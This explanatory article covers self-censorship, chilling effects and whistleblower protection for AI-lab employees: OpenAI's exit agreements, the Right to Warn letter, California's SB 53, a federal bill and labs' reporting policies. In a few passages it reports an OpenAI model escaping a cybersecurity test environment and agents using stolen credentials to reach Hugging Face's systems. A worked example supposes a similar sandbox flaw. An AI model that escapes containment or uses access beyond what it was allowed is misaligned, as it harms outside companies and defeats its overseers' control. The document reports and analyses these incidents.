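# Anonymity, self-censorship and chilling effects in public debate about AI risk

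## What counts as a chilling effect, and what is ordinary silence

The debate about AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that build it or depend on a handful of funders. Some of them say less in public than they do among colleagues, or speak only anonymously. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of a penalty deters lawful speech. But people also keep quiet because they promised to, because they think silence will be more persuasive, or because they have nothing to say, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

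In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and formerly at its rival OpenAI, announced his resignation on the social network X and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, panic followed because millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely debate and calculate such odds. These discussions had never been secret. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told a journalist the year before that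 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Some of the gap between what the labs and the public knew existed because few outsiders had been listening, not because researchers had held back.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe or extinction. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Axios noted that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years and Amodei's is for a much wider range of bad outcomes.

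The people who argue about such numbers include employees of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), university researchers, staff of charities and government institutes, and lately politicians. They disagree about whether a system far more capable than people would escape its makers' control. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control unless methods of making AI act as people intend improve. Sceptics reply that AI systems are nowhere near that capable, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way, or that such talk is advertising. Many people read Hubinger's post as an attempt to promote Anthropic weeks before a planned sale of shares. Sceptics can hold back too, for instance when an employer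 or funder assumes the danger is real.

### Two definitions

A chilling effect occurs when someone withholds or alters lawful speech for fear of a penalty, such as by softening a warning into a mild remark about "challenges". If fear of prosecution stops an engineer from selling a model's stolen files, that is not a chilling effect, because the sale would be unlawful and the law is meant to prevent it. If a researcher says nothing because nobody asked, that is ordinary silence, because fear played no part.

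Self-censorship is broader than a chilling effect. It means withholding or softening a view because of the expected reaction, even if that reaction is not a penalty. A researcher who drops the subject at dinner because her friends roll their eyes is censoring herself, though she has no punishment to fear. The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal, quoted by the legal scholar Penney in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), limits the term to cases where no formal obstacle prevents the person from speaking. A contract that forbids the statement is such an obstacle, so by his definition an employee who obeys it is not censoring herself.

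American constitutional law uses "chilling effect" more narrowly. The doctrine grew out of the anti-communist measures of the McCarthy era. The First Amendment Encyclopedia cites a 1964 case in which the Supreme Court struck down loyalty oaths that Washington State required of its employees. Youn (2013) accordingly defines the effect in terms of government action that indirectly deters a speaker. That definition excludes a company that fires a critic and a crowd that abuses one online, even if the critic reasons the same way as someone deterred by the government. Helen Norton points out, in an abstract on LexBlog for a 2025 article, that people who fear for their safety because of another speaker also speak less and speak differently.

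### Fear of punishment, or conformity to a norm

The standard theory of chilling effects comes from Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. A person may know that what she wants to say is lawful, but also that courts make mistakes, statutes can be vague, and defending a case costs money even if she wins. If she is rational, she weighs those risks against the value of speaking and avoids saying anything close to unlawful. Schauer had in mind fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of a government benefit, and regarded the theory as a branch of decision theory.

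Penney thinks this gets the psychology wrong. Most people do not know the law well enough to calculate their legal risk, and one review of research on criminal deterrence described the effects as "modest to negligible". He attributes chilling effects to uncertainty. Someone unsure whether a remark is safe or proper does what she believes others in her position would do. She stays silent where silence is the norm, but elsewhere she may repeat an approved phrase or the majority's opinion, or, in a quarrelsome online group, attack someone more harshly than she would have alone. Penney draws on research into the "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in the minority go quiet and so make the majority look larger. When most members of a group wrongly hold that belief, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. He also cites experiments in which a picture of eyes made people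 behave more conventionally. The evidence for this effect is weaker. Some meta-analyses found no effect on generosity, though the evidence seems stronger for dishonesty and other antisocial behaviour.

Schauer's and Penney's theories make different predictions about who will speak openly about AI risk. If a lab lifts every restriction on staff criticism and promises in writing to punish nobody, then on Schauer's theory those who believe the promise should start talking. On Penney's, little changes until they see colleagues of their own rank talking without embarrassment. Similarly, a professor with a secure post, whom no lab can punish, has no reason for silence on Schauer's theory, but she does on Penney's if her department regards talk of extinction as science fiction. The theories also differ on which views people hold back. A penalty for criticising an AI company leads people to play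 down its dangers in public. A norm pushes people towards whatever their group believes, so in a circle where everybody else puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 40%, a member who privately thinks it is 2% may be the one who stays quiet.

Each theory could be right in some cases. Penney accepts that deterrence can play a role when a threat is personal, and expects a stronger chill the more closely the threat singles someone out. Much of his evidence against rational calculation comes from research on ordinary offenders, who seldom know the rules they break. An employee who has reviewed a severance agreement with a lawyer and knows exactly how much money she could lose is much closer to the person Schauer imagined.

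### Four reasons for saying nothing

Informed people also keep quiet for ordinary reasons other than fear. Some have a duty of confidentiality because they have promised to protect information such as unreleased test results or security arrangements. Some practise strategic restraint, judging that a milder statement or none at all will persuade better or do less harm. Many experts have no settled view or no time to comment.

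One way to tell a chilling effect from ordinary silence is to ask whether the person would speak if a single circumstance changed. The first step is to check that she has a view at all, by asking whether she has told it to anyone in private and would write it down if she had a free afternoon. If so, the next step is to imagine that nobody could ever punish her for saying it. If she would now speak, the reason for her silence was fear. If she would still wait for her employer to release her from a promise, it was duty. If she would speak only to an audience she expected to persuade, it was tactics.

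Silence that comes from a duty of confidentiality can be hard to distinguish from silence that comes from fear, because employers back the duty with penalties. A useful test is whether an employee would keep the secret even if no one could trace the leak to her. The duty also covers facts more readily than opinions. A researcher may owe her employer silence about an unreleased model and still be free to say that her p(doom) is 20%, so confidentiality alone rarely explains a missing opinion. An employee who is both frightened and discreet will stay silent even if the fear is removed, and an investigator who tested only for that would wrongly conclude that fear had played no part. People also tend to describe their silence as tactical rather than frightened because it makes them look better.

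Under Schauer's theory, an employee whom nobody has threatened can still be chilled if she believes a penalty is possible, perhaps because she watched a colleague lose a job or read a clause in her contract. If a credible written assurance that she would not be penalized would get her to talk, she has been chilled. If she would still say nothing because people on her team do not post about such things, she is self-censoring, which Penney would count as a chilling effect and Schauer would not. In either case, a court would want more than her word. Penney recounts that in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away plaintiffs who said government surveillance had chilled them, calling their injuries self-inflicted and too speculative.

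A researcher who puts the risk from AI at 5% in public and 30% in private may not be concealing anything. She could consistently give 5% for extinction within ten years and 30% for some catastrophe this century, so the first thing to check is whether both numbers answer the same question. If they do, she has altered her speech, and the test is whether she would say 30% on the record if her job were secure, or only to listeners she thought ready for it. Saying 5% because of social pressure would be preference falsification, the public statement of a view that differs from one's private one. But the private figure is not necessarily the sincere one. If her colleagues all say 30%, she may be saying it to fit in with them and giving her real estimate in public.

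The expert who declines every interview is the weakest candidate for a chilling effect. Refusing even requests about harmless subjects suggests that she is busy or dislikes journalists. Her silence counts as ordinary unless some pattern gives reason to suspect otherwise. For example, she might talk freely about chip design and go quiet only when asked about extinction, or she might have given interviews until a colleague lost a job over one.

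### What speaking costs

Where a penalty is possible, one can write the speaker's choice as a rule. She speaks if

b > p × L + c

where b is the benefit of speaking to herself, p the chance of a penalty as she judges it, L the size of the penalty, and c the social cost, such as awkwardness at work or a lost friendship. Schauer's theory is about the term p × L. Penney's is mostly about c, with the added doubt whether people do the sum at all.

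Suppose an employee owns $2 million in company shares that she would lose if the company retaliated against her for speaking, and she thinks the chance of that is one in ten. Her expected loss, the probability of retaliation times the amount she would lose (p × L), is 0.1 × $2,000,000, or $200,000. Even if she faced no social penalty, speaking would have to be worth more than that to her personally. By her estimate, the company would not retaliate nine times out of ten, so an outsider who sees no punishments may conclude that she was free to speak.

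The sum understates the deterrent for most people, who would pay more than the average loss to avoid a gamble with $2 million. Suppose the employee's total wealth, including her shares, is $2.5 million, and that losing half of it would hurt her equally at any level of wealth (economists call this logarithmic utility). She would then pay about $370,000 to avoid the risk.

Most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose her warning leads to a safety rule worth $10 million to the American public. That is fifty times her expected loss, but her own share is a few cents. Unless she also gains respect or peace of mind worth $200,000 to her, she stays quiet. If ten colleagues know the same thing, each has a further reason to wait, because whoever speaks bears the loss and the other nine benefit anyway.

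A person who cares about strangers counts part of their gain as her own. In this example, if the warning were certain to work, she would speak if she valued each dollar of their gain at more than two cents, which takes only modest concern for others. At a one-in-ten chance of success, the threshold rises to twenty cents. A smaller penalty can also lead someone to speak. Coxon posted as he resigned, when he no longer had that job to lose. Hubinger was still in his post when he named a figure above 10%, but his company's chief executive had already said 25%, so he could reasonably think p was small.

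### Measuring speech that never happened

Chilling effects are hard to prove because nobody can count what people decided not to say. According to the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, quoted in *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), the main evidence is often a person's own claim to have held back. Accepting such claims at face value would let anyone establish a chilling effect, he argues, but stronger proof is usually impossible to produce. One way around this is to compare counts of a measurable activity from before and after the date the fear began.

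Penney used Wikipedia to look for a chilling effect. In June 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published leaks from Edward Snowden about mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had been punished for it. If views of sensitive articles fell after that month but views of other articles did not, fear of being watched would be a plausible cause.

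He took 48 English-language articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, among them "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all, and had 415 internet users rate how sensitive the topics were. His method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after. The analyst then measures the jump at the break and the change in slope.

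Average monthly views fell about 19%, from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 after them. The fitted lines showed an immediate drop of more than 30%. The article on Hamas distorted these results because its views surged during the Gaza fighting of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was about 24%, and views went from rising by 41,421 a month before the disclosures to falling by 26,092 a month after them.

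Fear cannot account for all of that, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month. That leaves nine or ten percentage points to explain. Penney therefore ran the same analysis on articles about domestic security agencies, infrastructure and the site's most popular subjects, and found no statistically significant break in June 2013 in any of the groups. The contrast with the terrorism articles is weaker than this suggests. In one version of the analysis, the security articles fell by 19% and the most sensitive terrorism articles by 26%. The gap widened only after a correction for correlation between neighbouring months, which changed the figures to 7% and 25%. The reversal of the long-term trend also appears only when the Hamas article is excluded.

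Penney had no true control group, since the news could reach everyone, and he could not tell from page views whether readers went to another site instead. Other studies of the same event found smaller or briefer effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker measured a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the anonymity browser Tor, and saw changes that faded quickly. There was probably a real chilling effect in the summer of 2013, but it has not been proven permanent.

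Penney measured what people read rather than what they said. To apply his design to AI risk, a researcher would need a sudden event with a known date, such as a widely reported dismissal, and counts of lab employees' posts about risk and about other subjects before and after it. Those counts would be tiny compared with Penney's 81 million page views, and they would exclude anyone who was already too cautious to post before the event.

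## Contracts, equity and the law on what lab employees may say

Some of the pressure on lab employees to keep quiet comes from their contracts. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, covers information that the employee learned at work. Frontier labs have good reason to want one, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model, and a description of the lab's defences would help a thief get past them. The agreement also covers unreleased test results, so an employee who has seen a model misbehave may say publicly that she is worried but has to leave out the evidence.

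A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it is based on public information. A former employee bound by one cannot say that she finds the lab's published safety plan weak. These clauses are reasonable when two sides settle a dispute and each promises to stop attacking the other. They add little protection for secrets, which the confidentiality agreement already covers.

Some contracts also forbid the signer to reveal their terms. Companies often keep the size of a settlement private so that the next person to leave cannot use it to bargain. But if the hidden terms include a ban on criticism, people who don't know about the ban may mistake the signer's silence for approval.

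### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's exit agreements combined all of these restrictions. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the company had since at least 2017 asked departing staff to accept a lifelong ban on criticising it. Signers also promised to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential". Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

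From 2019 onwards, refusing to sign could also be expensive. Much of the pay at a frontier lab comes as equity, a stake in the company that an employee earns, or "vests", in instalments over several years. Vested equity is pay for work already done. OpenAI threatened to take it back, or to stop its owner from selling it, if she did not sign. (Unvested equity, such as Jacob Coxon held when he left Anthropic, normally lapses when an employee goes, whatever she says afterwards.)

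Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined, so by refusing he stood to gain only the freedom to criticise the company.

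The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in *Vox* on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over vested equity. OpenAI then promised not to take back vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from it unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

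Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the threat to do so did no harm, because the company had no reason to take shares from people who signed to keep them.

OpenAI's emails releasing former employees from these agreements differed. One former employee, who had worked there in 2017 and owned no equity, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that his email lifted the ban on criticism but still required him to keep the agreement secret. He thought he could not even say that OpenAI had released him, so he wrote to the company for permission. Others received an email saying that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce the Agreement", which probably covered the secrecy clause as well.

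In July 2024 a letter from anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public. Whistleblower Network News summarised its four allegations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, the agreements containing these violations were themselves confidential, and employees had to waive the awards that Congress created to encourage such reports. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025). In an August letter to Altman, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote that the agreements might be stifling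 protected disclosures.

The complaint was about what staff could tell the government. A company's contracts could comply fully with rule 21F-17 and still forbid a former employee to publish an essay criticizing its safety work.

Anthropic's agreements were milder. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention the terms. Anthropic had begun removing the terms from its standard agreements that June, let anyone who had signed them say so, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Former employees still have to guess what counts as a safety concern. Criticism of a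 skipped test probably would, but criticism of the company's lobbying is harder to classify.

### Silence as a signal

The LessWrong post about OpenAI was an attempt to find out who was still bound by the non-disparagement clause. It listed former OpenAI staff and invited anyone free of the clause to say so. Each person who did would make the others' silence slightly stronger evidence that they were still bound. The idea came from the "warrant canary". When an American intelligence agency demands a company's customer data, it can forbid the company to reveal the demand, so some firms post a notice that they have never received one and take it down if that changes.

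According to the post, more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported being released. It listed examples of people who had not publicly ruled out being under the ban, which did not mean that they were under it. Some of them by then worked in government or tested AI models, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Several people soon said publicly that they were not under the ban, including Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's research director, and their names were removed from the list.

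A government evaluator might have to report that OpenAI's latest model is unsafe. If she could face a ruinous lawsuit for harming the company's reputation, and could not tell her employer about that risk, nobody could fully rely on a favourable verdict from her. One commenter on the post that raised this concern thought it overdone, since officials avoid attacking individual companies anyway. Another replied that a hidden personal incentive against criticising a company matters a great deal when circumstances force an official to do so. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, also objected that the post had misread a clause against "interference". He thought the clause stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships and did not cover everything that might lower the company's value. The people who wrote the post were not sure he was wrong.

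The canary works only if most of the people who are free to speak do so. Suppose half of the former staff are still under the ban and stay silent. If only 20% of the others respond, the probability that a given silent person is under the ban rises from 50% to about 56%. If 90% respond, it rises to 91%. With a handful of replies and more than 500 names, silence was almost worthless as evidence about any individual.

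One reply came from a former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. She had signed the release, had since sold all her OpenAI equity, and could not recall weighing the financial penalties. She had assumed the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Even so, she thought many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to criticise labs honestly outside a small circle. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. She thought the clause mattered only for criticism based on public information, because confidentiality already blocked the rest. If she is typical, OpenAI's reversal left the most effective restriction, confidentiality, in place.

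### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter entitled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from airing their worries, and that whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, did not cover dangers that nobody had yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

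1. The company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
3. The company will support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other channels have failed.

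Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, four of them current OpenAI employees and two former ones. No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name. The only current Google DeepMind employee who did, Neel Nanda, said publicly that he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers.

The letter disclosed very little. It described no incident, alarming test result or broken promise, and readers had to trust that the signatories had something to reveal. Confidentiality agreements would explain some of that vagueness. Nanda's remark suggests another reason, that some signatories wanted the right to speak in case they needed it later. The anonymous signatures are decent evidence that OpenAI staff feared retaliation, but the letter gave outsiders little reason to think the labs were hiding a specific danger.

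Companies have the most reason to resist the fourth principle, because it would let each employee judge when the other channels had failed. They could accept the first principle without giving up any secrets, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have partly done so.

### What the law protects

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, and in most of the United States a private employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no statute forbids. A lab employee who gives a warning therefore depends on whistleblower law for protection.

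Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on a lab's tests of its models' hacking ability. She finds a flaw in the sealed test environment that could let a model reach the internet and break into other companies' computers. She expects this would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage but no deaths. Her manager adds an automatic alarm but refuses to delay the tests, which is legal as far as she knows. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar recent case, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

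Existing federal law probably would not protect her. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. If the lab had assured its investors that the test environment was secure, she could report a possible fraud to the SEC, and might receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the sanctions exceeded $1 million. That route has become less promising. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that SEC payments to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the agency has given less priority to enforcing rule 21F-17.

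California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report to the government or a superior what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. An engineer who knows of no violation would have more protection in New York, which also covers warnings about serious dangers to public health or safety even when no law has been broken.

California narrowed this gap for some lab employees with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code (2025), a company that trains frontier models may not use a contract to prevent a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk", or retaliate against the employee for reporting it. The employee can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power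 to investigate.

The engineer would have trouble meeting the law's conditions, which the legal research institute LawAI sets out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as meeting that threshold from public information. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who runs hacking tests, but no court has settled the definition's scope. The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The engineer's estimate, in the tens of millions of dollars, is well below that amount.

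SB 53 might still protect her in another way. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and any employee may report a breach. If her lab had promised secure testing in its framework and failed to provide it, she could report that failure, however small the expected damage. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, since employees have fewer breaches to report under a vague framework.

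These larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a stricter test. An employee who sent a sincere but poorly supported report could therefore be unprotected from retaliation if the company worked out who she was.

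SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win lawsuits over retaliation. An employee has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. A judge deciding whether to suspend the punishment during the case must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees". The official fine is small, at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill was amended to remove contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers have no claim under them.

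European law protects more people and, in some circumstances, covers disclosure to the press. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists contractors, suppliers, shareholders and job applicants among those it covers. Since August 2026 the Directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep the models secure, so an employee in Dublin who found the same flaw could plausibly report it as a breach. She could do so through the EU's secure reporting tool, launched in November 2025. She might even be protected if she went to a newspaper, if earlier reports had brought no proper response, if the danger was imminent or manifest,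 or if she reasonably expected an official report to lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The engineer in San Francisco can also send a report to Brussels, but European law would probably do little for her if her Californian employer then dismissed her.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May, comes closest to fitting the engineer's case. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any company, and would set no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The report could go to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a suitable person inside the company. Someone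 who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The measure had not become law by August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it.

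LawAI judged that the bill meets almost all of its criteria for good whistleblower legislation. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but think the phrase about an appropriate response could undo much of its benefit. In the example, the lab could point to its new alarm and argue that it had responded. The engineer would then have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, since "substantial and specific danger" already has decades of case law.

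Gitau and colleagues also worry about equity, because courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as lost pay. Self-reported figures put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay, half of it in equity, might lose her job and win her case a year later. If the court counts only her salary, twice her lost pay comes to $557,000, which replaces a year's full earnings but not the shares she would have earned in later years. If the court counts equity too, the award is about $1.1 million. An employee deciding whether to speak would have to allow for the smaller award, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

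The bill would leave two other groups exposed. Many lab employees are foreigners whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer's sponsorship, and the bill does not mention immigration status. Researchers at independent testing organisations often have no contract of their own with the lab whose model they examine, so on a plain reading the bill would not protect them if the lab retaliated.

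The bill would also do little about contracts that scare people out of reporting. It would prevent a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but an employee who has never heard of that rule will still obey the NDA. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on contracts that deter reporting, modelled on rule 21F-17. Such a ban would be a clear improvement under Schauer's theory, but under Penney's it would do less unless staff also saw colleagues report concerns without trouble.

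Neither the bill nor SB 53 would protect the engineer if she took her story to a journalist. Both also concern specific dangers, while most of the public argument about AI risk consists of broader judgements. An employee who tells a reporter that her p(doom) is 30% has not identified a flaw, a violation or a particular hazard. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might cover campaigning for an AI law but less clearly covers a forecast of extinction. For most such remarks, whether employees can speak safely depends on the wording of their contracts and the tolerance of their managers.

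### The labs' own policies

Companies can promise more than the law requires, and some now publish their internal rules on how staff may raise concerns. OpenAI was the first frontier lab to do so, in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies' policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025). The average scores were 4.9 for Google, 4.8 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. On individual criteria, most of which are scored up to 10, OpenAI got full marks for making its policy easy to find and Anthropic got zero. For the range of people protected, Anthropic scored 10 and OpenAI 3. The institute relied partly on what companies told it about unpublished rules, so a high score for a private policy deserves less confidence than a score for a policy that outsiders can check.

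Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for which safeguards more capable models need. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page document with a 13-page one. The new version covers contractors as well as employees, provides an anonymous hotline, and sets a target of acknowledging reports within two business days. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company. When someone raises a concern about AI safety, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this check is not a formal investigation. In the engineer's case, the team might confirm that her manager had the authority to run the tests, and then close the matter.

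The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises lab employees, called OpenAI's expanded Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the new version fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. AIWI found no right of appeal in the policy and no clear sign that the promise not to retaliate was legally binding beyond what statutes already require. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no comparable policy by then.

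AIWI also warns employees that reporting internally can be dangerous. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That number alone does not show that going straight to the government is safer, because most people report internally first. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a post from a 2025 campaign, cites SEC data in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem internally. A firmer reason for caution is the Supreme Court's ruling that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not cover people who report only to their employer.

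### Trade secrets and security

The companies' main argument for restrictions is that an employee who raises a concern can easily give away something valuable or dangerous. On the web page that presents its policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It forbids the latter except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance to US national security. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic supported one Californian bill, SB 1047, while criticising its whistleblower section, and later openly backed another, SB 53.

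The security argument is strong against public disclosure of technical details. If the engineer gave a newspaper the details of the flaw, attackers could read them before the lab had fixed it. The argument is much weaker against a confidential report to an official. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Like ordinary whistleblower law, this immunity does not clearly cover dangers that are legal. Secrecy can also make security worse if it stops staff from reporting weak defences, which is why the federal bill would explicitly let them report lapses that could lead to theft.

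The argument does not support a ban on criticism based on public information or a rule against stating one's p(doom). The difficult cases are conversations with outsiders who are neither officials nor journalists. An employee may want to ask an independent evaluator whether a test result is as worrying as it looks, but may be unable to describe it without revealing confidential information. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and the company cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

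## Dismissals, blocked publications and the fear of retaliation

Retaliation is a penalty imposed on someone for speaking, such as a dismissal, a lawsuit or a loss of funding. An employer that fires a critic will nearly always give some other reason, which may be true, so most disputes are about whether the criticism led to the dismissal. One test is to ask what the employer would have done to someone who broke the same rule but had never criticised anybody. If that person would have received only a warning, the critic's dismissal was partly retaliation, even though she broke the rule. An employer can also search for a breach because someone has criticised it. Frontier labs have strict rules about information, and their staff discuss their work all day, so a determined search will often find a breach.

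Colleagues can rarely tell whether a dismissal was justified. They know that someone has gone, but the investigation is confidential, sometimes to protect the person who lost the job. Even a justified dismissal can therefore deter them from speaking out.

Suppose an engineer who talks to outside evaluators as part of her job has $1 million in unvested shares and sees a 1% chance of being fired over those conversations. Then her employer dismisses a colleague who did similar work, saying he mishandled information. She thinks the company is probably telling the truth, and gives only a 30% chance that it fired him for talking to outsiders. She puts her own risk at 10% if it did, and still at 1% if it didn't. Without concluding that her employer did anything wrong, she now has an estimated risk of 3.7% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%), and her expected loss has risen from $10,000 to $37,000.

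Someone who fully believes the company may also become more careful. If she doesn't know what her colleague did with the information, she has to guess which of her own habits would count as mishandling, and may give up some that are acceptable. Schauer's theory describes how vague statutes have the same effect.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials. OpenAI had asked the evaluation nonprofit METR to examine the breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on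 safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for this.

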